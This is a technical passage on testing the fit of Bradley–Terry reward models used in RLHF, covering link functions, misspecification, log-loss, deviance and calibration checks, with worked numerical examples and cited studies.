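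Combining small groups of responses gives a much weaker guarantee than using one large complete graph. The definition of ε spreads the discrepancy over all *n*² entries in the probability table, but with three responses per prompt, people compare only *n* pairs. A threshold of 1/√(*nk*) then corresponds to a typical discrepancy of order 1/√*k* in each compared pair, regardless of the number of prompts. For several kinds of sparse graph, the paper's lower bounds are well below its upper bound, so a better test may exist.

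Both papers count the two orders of a pair, A shown first and B shown first, as separate comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives A the same chance of winning in either order. If A won 75% of the time when shown first and 65% when shown second, the model would fail even for a pair whose responses appear in no other pair. Detecting such a difference would require repeated labels in both orders.

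Makur and Singh applied the 2025 test to Chatbot Arena's votes, keeping track of which answer appeared first. They split the votes at random many times and compared each result with a cutoff that data from the assumed model would exceed 5% of the time. For small groups of the most frequently compared language models, about 10% of the results exceeded the cutoff. For 21 language models, about 60% did. The logistic and Gaussian links both fitted groups of up to about nine language models fairly well and larger groups worse.

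Order effects and the mix of prompts could both contribute to the poor fit. For example, people might rank the answers of three language models A, B, C on a third of prompts, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest, with nearly everyone agreeing on each prompt. A Bradley–Terry model with large score gaps could describe the choices on each prompt. But across all prompts, A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each about two-thirds of the time. Language models on a leaderboard can therefore form a cycle even when their answers to any one prompt do not.

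## How the reward model's assumptions enter the fit test

Preference data contain few loops, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward model connects the separate comparisons by computing every score with the same function of the text. Researchers can then test the Bradley–Terry model on pairs that share no responses, but the result depends on that function as well as on the logistic link.

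### One function for every prompt

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, write the function as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and the response. With φ for the features and η for the weights, the score gap in a pair is

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\eta^\top\big[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big]$$

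so only the differences between the two responses' features matter. If the features stay fixed, training the reward model amounts to a logistic regression on these differences. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features and GPT-3 has 12,288.

Shared weights can turn pairs from different prompts into a loop. Suppose one feature records whether a response includes a worked example and another whether it opens with a greeting. Two responses to a question about fractions differ only in the worked example, and two responses to a question about taxes differ only in the greeting. On a question about chess, one response has both features and the other has neither. The score gap on the chess question must equal the sum of the other two gaps. If people choose the response with the worked example 70% of the time on the fractions question and the response with the greeting 70% of the time on the tax question,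 the logistic link implies that they choose the chess response with both 84.5% of the time, just as it would for three responses to a single prompt.

A developer could find 1,000 prompts of each kind and compare the three win rates, which requires only one label per pair.

The same principle applies to real reward models, which have many more features. With 4,096 weights and 100,000 pairs, the score gaps must satisfy at least 95,904 independent linear equations. If each response could have any score and no two pairs shared a response, the gaps could take any values. The equations therefore come from the assumption that the same weighted features determine every score, and a test that uses them also tests that assumption.

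### Three premises in one claim

Let *s*ᵢ be +1 if the label of pair *i* favors the first response and −1 if it favors the second. A fit test examines the claim that, for some reward function *r* in a class 𝓡,

$$P(\text{all labels}\mid\text{all texts})=\prod_i F\big(s_i\,[\,r(x_i,y_{i1})-r(x_i,y_{i2})\,]\big),\qquad F=\sigma$$

The claim combines three premises:

- **Link function.** The choice probability is the logistic function of the score gap, and the same function applies to every prompt.
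- **Reward class.** The true scores come from a function in 𝓡, the set of functions that the reward model can represent.
- **Independent labels.** For given texts, one label carries no information about another, which is why the formula multiplies the probabilities.

Other authors divide the claim differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions: preferences are transitive, they follow from a single score, only the difference in scores matters, and pairs are independent, with no annotator effects. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) divides the link premise into three conditions. The difference in perceived quality between the two responses must follow a logistic distribution, the distribution's mean must equal the score gap, and its scale must be 1.

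*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates two sources of misspecification. The choice probabilities may not be the assumed function of any score difference, or the true reward may lie outside the class of reward functions the developer chose. Either can occur alone and produce a poor fit.

If the labels contradict the claim, at least one premise is false, but the contradiction does not show which. Even if the labels agree with the claim, two premises may be false in ways that cancel out.

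### An example with one feature

Suppose each response has a single feature *z*, such as its level of detail, and people compare every response with a reference response at *z* = 0. The true reward is *z*. The noise is Gaussian, scaled so that the difference between two responses' noise terms has variance 1. People then choose the response over the reference with probability Φ(*z*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

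A model with logistic noise can give exactly the same probabilities if its reward is

$$r(z)=\operatorname{logit}\Phi(z)=\ln\frac{\Phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}$$

The reference has a reward of zero under this formula, and the logistic function undoes the logit, leaving Φ(*z*).

| *z* | Reward with Gaussian noise | Reward with logistic noise | Chance of beating the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
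| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.76 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.61 | 99.9% |

No number of comparisons with the reference can distinguish these models, even with a million labels at every value of *z*.

Now suppose that people also compare a response at *z* = 2 with one at *z* = 1. With Gaussian noise the gap is 1, and with logistic noise it is 3.76 − 1.67 = 2.09, so the predictions are

$$\Phi(2-1)=0.841\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}\Phi(2)-\operatorname{logit}\Phi(1)\big)=0.890$$

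If the reference comparisons have already fixed the other probabilities, about 400 labels are enough to tell these apart, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each label can come from a different prompt.

This test works only if the score is the same function of *z* on every prompt. If the reward can also depend on the prompt, the logistic model can predict 0.841 by using a gap of 1.67 instead of 2.09 on the new prompts, and the Gaussian model can predict 0.890 by using a gap of 1.23. Nothing prevents either change, because the responses on the new prompts appear in no other pair.

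| The reward can be | Logistic link | Gaussian link |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed multiple of *z* | cannot fit the reference comparisons | fits them and predicts 0.841 for the new pairs |
| any function of *z* | fits them and predicts 0.890 | fits them and predicts 0.841 |
| any function of *z* and the prompt | fits them and can match any probability for the new pairs | fits them and can match any probability for the new pairs |

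Comparing all three responses on the same prompt would form a loop and make the link functions distinguishable again, even if the reward depends on the prompt. Under the logistic model, two gaps of 1.67 would add up to 3.34, but the comparison of *z* = 2 with the reference requires a gap of 3.76.

### Several explanations for one misfit

Suppose a developer fits the logistic model to the reference comparisons, with a reward that can be any function of *z*, and then collects 400 labels comparing *z* = 2 with *z* = 1. The model predicts 356 wins for the more detailed response, but that response wins only 336 times. If the labels are independent, this shortfall is 3.2 standard errors, so the test rejects the model. A failure of any one of the premises could explain the shortfall.

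| Premise that fails | Possible explanation for 336 wins |
|---|---|
| Link function | The noise is Gaussian and the reward is *z* |
| Reward class | The noise is logistic, but detail adds less to the reward on these prompts |
| Independent labels | The choice probability is 89.0%, but a few annotators who care less about detail gave many of the labels |

The last explanation requires only weak dependence between labels. Suppose ten annotators each labeled 40 of the pairs, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the number of wins is then 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95 times as large as with independent labels. The shortfall is only 1.9 standard errors, so the usual 5% test no longer rejects the model. A developer who ignored the dependence would reject a correct model about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

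Independence is the easiest assumption to check, because a developer who knows which annotator gave each label can test whether labels from the same person tend to err in the same direction. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) reviews statistical models that allow for such dependence and considers them more realistic, but notes that numerical difficulties complicate their use.

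A fit test rejects the Bradley–Terry model on real votes from Chatbot Arena, but the cause of the misfit is unknown. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairings of 32 language models, leaving out ties and pairings with fewer than 100 votes. These pairings contain 43 independent loops. No set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. About 1 in 125 simulated datasets had a share as large as the real one.

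Xing attributes the excess to voters paying more attention to some differences than to others. Consistent with this, the excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer may take more effort. But Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across prompts and annotators can also produce cycles. A wrong link could also explain the excess. The misfit was small. After allowing for sampling noise, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, while a fair coin toss carries one bit.

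Research on simpler tasks shows that the assumption about reward can by itself cause a misfit. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied comparisons between short segments of behavior. Most earlier work scored a segment by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues instead used regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones.

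In one of their illustrations, one car is heading for a wall but has not hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher summed reward because the scrape is penalized and the crash has not happened. The second has lower regret, and they expect most people to prefer it. They then collected human preferences in a grid-based game, and regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Both models used the logistic link, so a researcher who assumed summed reward could have blamed the link for errors that came from the score.

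Regret and summed reward give the same predictions when both segments start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Complete answers to a single question mostly meet these conditions, so the result does not directly apply to them. It may matter more for conversations, where a reply affects what comes next.

### How a wrong model can pass

In the one-feature example, the logistic model passes every test that uses only the reference comparisons, because the fitted reward compensates for the error in the link function. The true reward increases by the same amount with each additional unit of *z*, but the fitted reward increases by 1.67 for the first unit, 2.09 for the second and 2.85 for the third.

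A good fit therefore supports the predicted probabilities for the kinds of pairs in the test, but not necessarily the scores behind them. This may help explain why researchers disagree about how much the noise distribution matters. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 paper by Stern suggesting that the choice matters little in applications, but its own results show that the choice can make a significant difference when estimating the model's parameters. Psychologists had studied the problem much earlier. Yellott's *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (1980) builds on work that determined when different noise distributions are empirically indistinguishable.

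A wrong link can also compensate for a reward class that is too narrow, so it may fit better than the right link. Suppose the noise is logistic and the true reward is logit Φ(*z*), but the developer allows only multiples of *z*. The Gaussian link would fit the reference comparisons perfectly, while the logistic link would not. A developer who chose the better-fitting link would therefore choose the wrong noise distribution.

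### What training finds when no allowed model fits

Developers train a reward model whether or not its premises hold. Theorem 5.2 of Pukdee and colleagues explains why training on unlimited data then finds the closest allowed model. Leaving out a constant factor, they write the expected log-loss of a reward function *r* as

$$L(r)=C+\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_r\big)\Big]$$

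where *p* is a pair's true choice probability, *p*ᵣ is the model's prediction, and *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons.

The proof groups together the labels for each pair, whichever response won. If people choose the first response 70% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the average log-loss is

$$-0.7\ln 0.8-0.3\ln 0.2=0.639$$

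A prediction of 70% would give a loss of 0.611, the lowest possible for this pair. The remaining 0.028 is the divergence. Since the reward function cannot affect the 0.611, training can lower the loss only by bringing the predictions closer to the true probabilities.

If some allowed reward function gives the right probability for every compared pair, training finds those probabilities no matter how often people compare each pair. If no allowed function does, training reduces errors on some pairs by allowing errors on others. The fitted rewards then depend on how often each pair is compared, so collecting different pairs can change them even when nobody's preferences have changed.

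The one-feature example shows this with a wrong link and a correct reward class. Suppose the true noise is Gaussian, and a developer fits a logistic model whose reward must be a multiple of *z*. The best-fitting multiple is 1.67 if all the pairs compare *z* = 1 with the reference, and 6.61/3, or 2.20, if they all compare *z* = 3 with the reference. For two responses one unit apart in *z*, the first model correctly predicts that people choose the more detailed one 84.1% of the time, while the second predicts 90.0%.

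The choice of which pairs to compare can reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three responses in which most people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. The preference for B over C is much stronger than the other two because people notice that difference more easily. The table uses this example at a moderate scale and adds a case with more comparisons of A and B.

| Comparison | People choose the first | Fitted with equal shares of labels | Fitted with 60% of labels on A and B, 20% on each other pair |
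|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 59.9% | 46.9% | 54.6% |
| A over C | 59.9% | 72.8% | 75.7% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 75.2% | 72.2% |

When each pair gets an equal share of the labels, the fitted model ranks B above A, although most people prefer A. This happens because B's wins over C raise its score so much. If the direct comparison between A and B gets a larger share, the model ranks A above B. Xing proves that when all probabilities are close to one half, training approximates a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair's share of the labels as its weight.

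*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a related example with four responses split into two groups. The average log-odds favor the first group, mostly because one of its responses beats one from the second group 98% of the time. Yet the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the first group a lower average reward. The example shows that the paper's measure of which group people favor may not predict the fitted rewards when the model is misspecified.

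More labels move the fitted model toward the allowed model closest to the truth, but they don't reduce the gap between that closest model and the truth. In their Theorem C.1, Pukdee and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry link is right but allow the true reward to lie outside the reward class. Part of their bound on the error in the score gaps shrinks with more labels, but the part due to misspecification does not. The bound also gets worse when reward functions can agree on the compared pairs but differ widely on the responses the developer cares about.

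Ye and colleagues first train a separate, more flexible model of preferences, then use its predictions to reduce random error in the reward model. If the reward model is misspecified, their method still approaches the same closest model as ordinary training, so it doesn't reduce the loss from misspecification.

### Means, spreads and attention

One way to weaken the link premise is to let the noise vary between responses. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward *r* and a standard deviation *s*, which describes how much judgments of the response vary. The choice probability is

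$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves in Proposition 1 that pairwise labels do not identify both the means and the standard deviations. The choice probability depends on the difference in means divided by a combined standard deviation. Adding the same number to every mean leaves the difference unchanged, and multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a choice probability of 76.0%, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

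Collecting more labels for the same pair cannot distinguish the two versions, because both predict the same choice frequency. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids the scaling problem by fixing the size of the noise in advance, so only the zero point of the reward scale remains arbitrary.

Scaling every mean and standard deviation in the dataset by a single factor only changes the units. But the same algebra allows a different factor for each prompt, because people never compare responses across prompts. A larger standard deviation on an ethics question than on a recipe may therefore reflect a larger scale, which also applies to the means, rather than more variation in judgments. Only the assumption that one network computes all the means and standard deviations links the scales of different prompts.

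Fang and colleagues compared Gaussian and Bradley–Terry reward models on datasets with several annotators per pair. After training on MultiPref, the Gaussian model chose the better response 73.2% of the time on the RewardBench test set, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. After training on HelpSteer3, the Gaussian model scored 78.7% and Bradley–Terry 79.4%. They take the similar results as support for adding constraints, and they prove that two additional quality labels per response can identify both quantities. The similar accuracy could also mean that varying the noise adds little when the model only has to choose the better response.

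Xing proves a broader result for judges with limited attention. In this model, the log-odds ℓ of a choice depend on the reward gap Δ that people would perceive after careful thought, on an attention multiplier β, and on a default tendency η, such as a preference for the response shown first:

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta$$

Each row of the table gives log-odds of 0.85, and so a choice probability of 70%.

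| Reward gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | People notice a modest difference in quality |
| 8.5 | 0.1 | 0 | People mostly miss a large difference |
| −1 | 1 | 1.85 | A strong habit outweighs a difference in the other direction |

Xing's Proposition 3 shows that any rewards and any attention multipliers can produce the observed probabilities if the defaults can be adjusted to make up the difference. Even without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair can produce those probabilities if attention can vary from pair to pair. Collecting more labels or training a larger reward model cannot determine which of these explanations is correct.

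This result allows judges' attention and habits to vary without limit, which is more than most researchers would grant. If attention is the same everywhere and judges have no defaults, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. But that is another assumption about the judges that choice probabilities alone cannot confirm.

### Whether a large neural network solves the problem

One could argue that the reward premise holds because a large neural network can represent almost any function of the text. If such a network failed a fit test, either the link or the assumption that the labels are independent would then have to be wrong.

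The convergence theorem by Sun and colleagues lends some support to this reply, but it assumes the logistic link. If the one-feature example had Gaussian noise, a network trained on the reference comparisons would approach logit Φ(*z*) instead of *z*. Both are smooth functions that a network can represent, so the fit would be perfect even though the reward was wrong. In the simulations in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), models that assumed a logistic link also learned inaccurate rewards when the true link was linear.

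A more flexible network makes the reward premise safer but weakens the test of the link. If the network can treat every prompt differently, it can adjust the rewards to remove any misfit, so no misfit can count against the link. This is like the last row of the earlier table, where both links can match any probability for the new pairs. A less flexible network leaves some misfits, but any of these might be due to the network's own limits.

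Reward models used in practice can fit unusual patterns in the training data, but they also generalize across prompts, so developers can test them on new pairs. The restrictions that make this test possible come from the network's design, its earlier training on text and its training on preferences. Nobody has written these restrictions down as a class of reward functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inferred reward as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", so a poor prediction on a new kind of prompt may reflect poor generalization rather than a wrong link function.

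Refitting the same network with a Gaussian link would show which combination of network and link predicts new labels better, but not which link is right, because the network might generalize better from the rewards that one link requires. The same result across many different networks would be stronger evidence, though networks trained on similar text may share the same weaknesses.

Comparing several responses to the same prompt offers a way to test the link without relying on a narrow reward class. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies the case in which the link is unknown. Choice probabilities alone then fix the score gaps only up to a transformation *m* that preserves their order. But if *u* is the gap between A and B and *v* is the gap between B and C, the transformed gaps must also add up:

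$$m(u+v)=m(u)+m(v)$$

If this holds over a wide enough range of gaps, *m* can only multiply every gap by a constant. Theorem 3 states the conditions, which include prompts where people might compare any two of three responses. Under these conditions, unlimited data would identify the score gaps up to a common scale. One could then plot the choice probability against the score gap and see whether the curve is logistic. The argument still requires the same link for every prompt, and a prompt with unusually noisy judgments would violate that requirement.

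## What accuracy, loss and calibration checks show

Developers can evaluate a reward model without a formal fit test by checking how well it predicts labels held out from training. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on such labels, its calibration and the behavior of the language model trained on it, rather than by its raw scores. Accuracy, log-loss and calibration need only one label per pair because each averages over many pairs.

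### Accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. If people split 70/30 on every pair, even a perfect model is right only 70% of the time. In general, if *p* is a pair's choice probability, the highest possible accuracy on a dataset is

$$\tfrac12+\mathbb{E}\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big|$$

If people are unanimous on every pair, an accuracy of 70% means that the model gets 30% of the preferences wrong. Rodríguez makes the general point in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data* that a model can fit well and still predict poorly, because some outcomes are hard to predict.

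Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gap. Multiplying every score by ten would turn a predicted probability of 70% into 99.98% without changing which response the model favors. Accuracy cannot test the link function either, because the logistic and Gaussian links always favor the same response when given the same scores. The small differences in accuracy that Fang and colleagues found between Gaussian and Bradley–Terry reward models must have arisen because the networks learned different scores.

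An experiment with corrupted labels shows how little accuracy depends on choice probabilities. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. Accuracy held up well until they had swapped 30–40% of the labels. With 30% swapped, models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93–95% of their best accuracy, and those trained on Anthropic's data kept 79–93%. The predicted probabilities, however, moved toward one half.

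Swapping 30% of labels changes a choice probability from *p* to 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so 0.9 becomes 0.66 and 0.7 becomes 0.58. The majority stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. So a reward model can be badly wrong about how often people choose each response while still picking the more popular one.

### Log-loss and the noise floor

Log-loss does depend on the predicted probability. With *q* for the predicted probability, its expected value on held-out labels has the same two parts as in training on unlimited data:

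$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big],\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The first term is the noise floor, the loss that would remain if every prediction were exactly right. The second is the loss due to errors in the predictions.

Log-loss and squared error are good for ranking models because all models tested on the same pairs have the same noise floor. If people choose the first response 70% of the time, about 600 labels give an 80% chance of showing that a prediction of 70% is better than one of 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

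A single model's loss is much harder to interpret. In each row of the table, the reward model predicts 0.7 for every pair and has the same expected loss.

| True choice probabilities | Held-out loss | Noise floor | Loss due to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every pair | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 for half the pairs, 0.5 for the rest | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| 1 for 70% of pairs, 0 for the rest | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |

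If a model reaches a held-out loss of 0.509, the floor is at most 0.509, apart from sampling error, and a better model can lower that bound. But single labels can't show that the floor is above zero, because people might be unanimous on every pair. Estimating the floor requires repeated labels on the same pairs.

The lowest achievable loss also varies between datasets. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the outputs of a panel of judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and reached a log-loss of 0.006. Using only the five most accurate judges gave 0.013, and guessing 50% every time would give 0.693. Labels on this benchmark must therefore be almost fully predictable. A loss of 0.5 would be very poor on it but could be nearly perfect on crowdworkers' labels.

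Li also shows that more information never raises the lowest achievable loss. A model's lowest achievable loss may therefore be well above the noise floor. In the earlier example of answers with arithmetic mistakes, a reward model that could not do arithmetic could not get its loss below 0.611, even though annotators with calculators would agree on every pair.

### Why the training loss cannot test the fit

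Statisticians often test a fitted model using its deviance, which compares the model with a saturated one that gives every distinct input its own probability. When each input has many labels, the saturated model predicts the observed win rates, and the deviance of a correct model roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. A deviance much larger than expected under that distribution indicates a poor fit.

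With one label per pair, the saturated model predicts every label with certainty and has a loss of zero, so a fitted model's deviance is twice its total training loss. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) explains that the chi-squared distribution then no longer applies.

Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response in pair *i*, and 0 otherwise. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the two responses' features, *g*ᵢ = η·*d*ᵢ the score gap, and *q*ᵢ = σ(*g*ᵢ) the predicted probability. The deviance is

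$$D=2\sum_i\big[\ln(1+e^{g_i})-y_i g_i\big]$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to every weight is zero, so

$$\sum_i (y_i-q_i)\,d_i=0$$

Multiplying each of these equations by its weight and adding them up gives Σ*y*ᵢ*g*ᵢ = Σ*q*ᵢ*g*ᵢ. We can therefore replace *y*ᵢ with *q*ᵢ in the deviance:

$$D=2\sum_i\big[\ln(1+e^{g_i})-q_i g_i\big]=2\sum_i H(q_i)$$

The formula no longer contains the labels, so the deviance depends on them only through the fitted probabilities. Tygert and Ward (2013), in *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression*, credit this result to McCullagh and Nelder, among others, and warn that it makes the deviance a poor measure of fit.

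The average training loss always equals the loss we would expect if the fitted probabilities were true. A model that fits 0.7 to every pair has a training loss of 0.611 whether people split 70/30 on each pair or all agree. The Pearson statistic, another standard test, is the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its predicted variance. For this model, it always equals the number of pairs.

The same result holds for a reward model with a linear final layer, whether the layers below it are fixed or trained, if developers minimize the log-loss without a penalty until training converges. The derivation requires only that multiplying every score by a common factor close to 1 would not lower the training loss. Rescaling the final layer's weights multiplies every score in this way, so the condition holds once training has fully converged.

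Reward models often don't meet these requirements exactly. Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single pass through the data, which may not reach a minimum. A penalty on large weights also changes the formula. One of the reward models in *RewardUQ* (2026) has a linear final layer on fixed features, and its training adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss. At the minimum, the average training loss is lower than the average of *H*(*q*ᵢ) by λ times that sum. The training loss still depends only on the fitted model, so it is no more useful as a test.

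A network flexible enough to predict every training label can push its training loss toward zero, even if people are evenly split on every pair. With a Gaussian link, the labels do not cancel exactly, because the equations at the minimum give the errors different weights.

Held-out labels do not have to satisfy these equations. If a reward model predicts 80% for pairs that people split 70/30, its held-out loss is 0.639, while the loss implied by its own predictions is 0.500. The difference shows that the model is overconfident.

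### Calibration and the 0.9/0.5 example

A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives the first response a probability *q* of winning, the first response wins a fraction *q* of the time. One label per pair is enough to test this, because calibration concerns the average choice probability across a large group of pairs. If a calibrated model predicts 0.7 for each of 1,000 held-out pairs, the first response should win about 700 times, and between 672 and 728 times in 95% of such samples.

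Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort pairs into bins by the predicted probability that the first response wins, find the absolute difference between the average prediction and the first response's win rate in each bin, and average these differences, giving larger bins more weight. Many datasets list the chosen response first, which would make the win rate 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* and Shen and colleagues avoid this by including every pair in both orders. A reward model that gave every response the same score would then be perfectly calibrated by this measure, because it would always predict 50% and each pair would contribute one win and one loss.

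A calibrated reward model can therefore still make large errors on individual pairs. Suppose language models A and B answer the same prompts, and people prefer A's answer 90% of the time on half the prompts and 50% of the time on the rest. A reward model that always predicts a 70% chance that people prefer A's answer is perfectly calibrated, since 70% is the average of 90% and 50%, but every prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

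| Predictions on the two halves | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Calibrated | Average error in *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 70% | 0.611 | yes | 0.20 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 70% | 0.509 | yes | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.5 | 70% | 0.581 | no | 0.045 |

All three models have the same accuracy, and the first two are both calibrated. The third is overconfident on half the pairs, but its predictions are much closer to the true probabilities than the first model's. Log-loss ranks the three correctly here, but it doesn't show that the second has reached the noise floor.

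A change in the mix of prompts can also undo calibration. If prompts with *p* = 0.5 increase from half to three-quarters of the dataset, A's win rate falls to 60%. A prediction of 0.7 is then too high on average, although nobody's preferences have changed.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related problem with using a language model's judgments in place of human labels. Calibration constrains only the judge's average error at each predicted probability. The errors can still be related to a feature such as length, and a reward model trained on the judgments may then give length the wrong weight.

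Halpern and colleagues set a stricter target, pairwise calibration. They train several reward functions and require that, for each pair, the share of functions that favor a response match the share of annotators who prefer it. Pairwise calibration would rule out predicting 0.7 for every pair in the example, but checking for it requires several annotators per pair.

### Calibration results from 2022 to 2026

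Bai and colleagues published calibration plots for Anthropic's reward models in 2022. They set aside 35% of their main dataset for testing, instead of the usual 5%, and plotted accuracy against the score gap between the two replies. For reward models trained and tested only on helpfulness data, accuracy followed the logistic curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

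They concluded that the scores reliably predicted how often people would prefer a reply, as long as the replies resembled the training data, the people resembled the crowdworkers, and the scores stayed within the tested range. The models were less well calibrated at higher scores.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the Bradley–Terry link, so a close match to the logistic curve is not direct evidence for that link. The match would be just as close in the earlier example with Gaussian noise and a single reference response.

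Most of the newer results use benchmarks. *RewardUQ* trained several kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, using language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. The calibration errors were below 0.1. The smaller models made more predictions near 50% and tended to be slightly overconfident in their other predictions.

*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real user interactions, reports a calibration error of 2.76% on the RM-Bench benchmark. It first fits a two-parameter logistic curve to half the test data to convert score gaps into probabilities, then measures the error on the other half. The low error therefore applies to the rescaled predictions, not to the probabilities that the standard Bradley–Terry formula gives for the original score gaps.

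Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured how well models on RewardBench 2 predict which of four responses is best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence may be a poor guide to correctness in these categories because a small error can make a whole answer wrong.

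Worse training data can lower the calibration error. Shen and colleagues found that swapping 30% of UltraFeedback labels reduced it from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the original model was overconfident and the swapped labels pulled predictions toward one half.

Benchmark results also depend on what the labels record. A benchmark that labels the response its creators consider correct does not sample people's choices. A reward model that correctly predicted a 70/30 split on every pair would look underconfident if the benchmark labeled the more popular response correct every time. Good calibration on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often annotators would choose each response.

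### Checking calibration within subgroups

Checking calibration within subgroups can reveal errors that cancel out. If the prompts with *p* = 0.9 are about cooking and those with *p* = 0.5 are about law, sorting by subject shows that a prediction of 0.7 is wrong for both.

Sorting cases only by their predictions would not reveal this. The widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, for example, divides cases into about ten groups by predicted probability and compares the expected and observed number of successes in each. These groups are arbitrary if every prediction is the same.

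Tygert and Ward use a classic dataset of 39 yes-or-no observations and two measured variables to demonstrate the problem. They fitted a model that ignored both variables and predicted the same probability for every case. A test that added up the errors in an arbitrary order detected nothing wrong with the model, with a p-value of 0.249. When they used the two variables to order the cases, only one of four million simulated datasets had an error as large as that of the real data.

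A more sophisticated test does not always help. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared more than twenty tests of logistic regression and recommend several over Hosmer–Lemeshow. But in data on low birth weight, a model that left out interactions between variables passed nearly all of them.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated in every group on a chosen list, and the groups can overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if medical questions are on the list, users can trust the predictions on average across medical questions. Dwork and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, multi-accuracy, under which only the average prediction in each group has to be right. A model could meet it while being overconfident on some cooking questions and underconfident on others, as long as the errors cancel out.

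*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language model judges, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges may favor the answer shown first, the longer answer or an answer from their own model family. The paper treats each bias as a calibration error within a group, such as pairs in which one answer is longer. On five datasets, its correction method reduced these errors and improved predictions of human choices.

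The method does not need a list of every group because it also looks for patterns in numerical representations of the text. But the paper proves that some biases can stay hidden if those representations capture neither the group nor the judge's errors. For example, a judge that always predicts 50% can be perfectly calibrated overall even though the first answer always wins in half the pairs and always loses in the other half. Specifying which pairs belong to a group removes this problem for that group.

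The number of labels also limits how many subgroups can be checked. Detecting an error of 5 percentage points around a prediction of 70% takes about 660 labels, so 100,000 labels are enough to check about 150 separate groups, while twenty yes-or-no features would define more than a million. Testing many overlapping groups also produces false alarms, about 500 in 10,000 tests at the 5% level even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

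Checking calibration within a subgroup still tests only an average, so a calibrated 50% prediction on legal questions does not show whether people are divided or unanimous on each question.

### Comparing Bradley–Terry with more general models

Bradley–Terry reward models remain the default, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). Researchers often compare them with more general models on held-out data. A general model may perform better because it can represent or learn more preferences, so a better result doesn't by itself show that human choices violate the Bradley–Terry assumption about noise.

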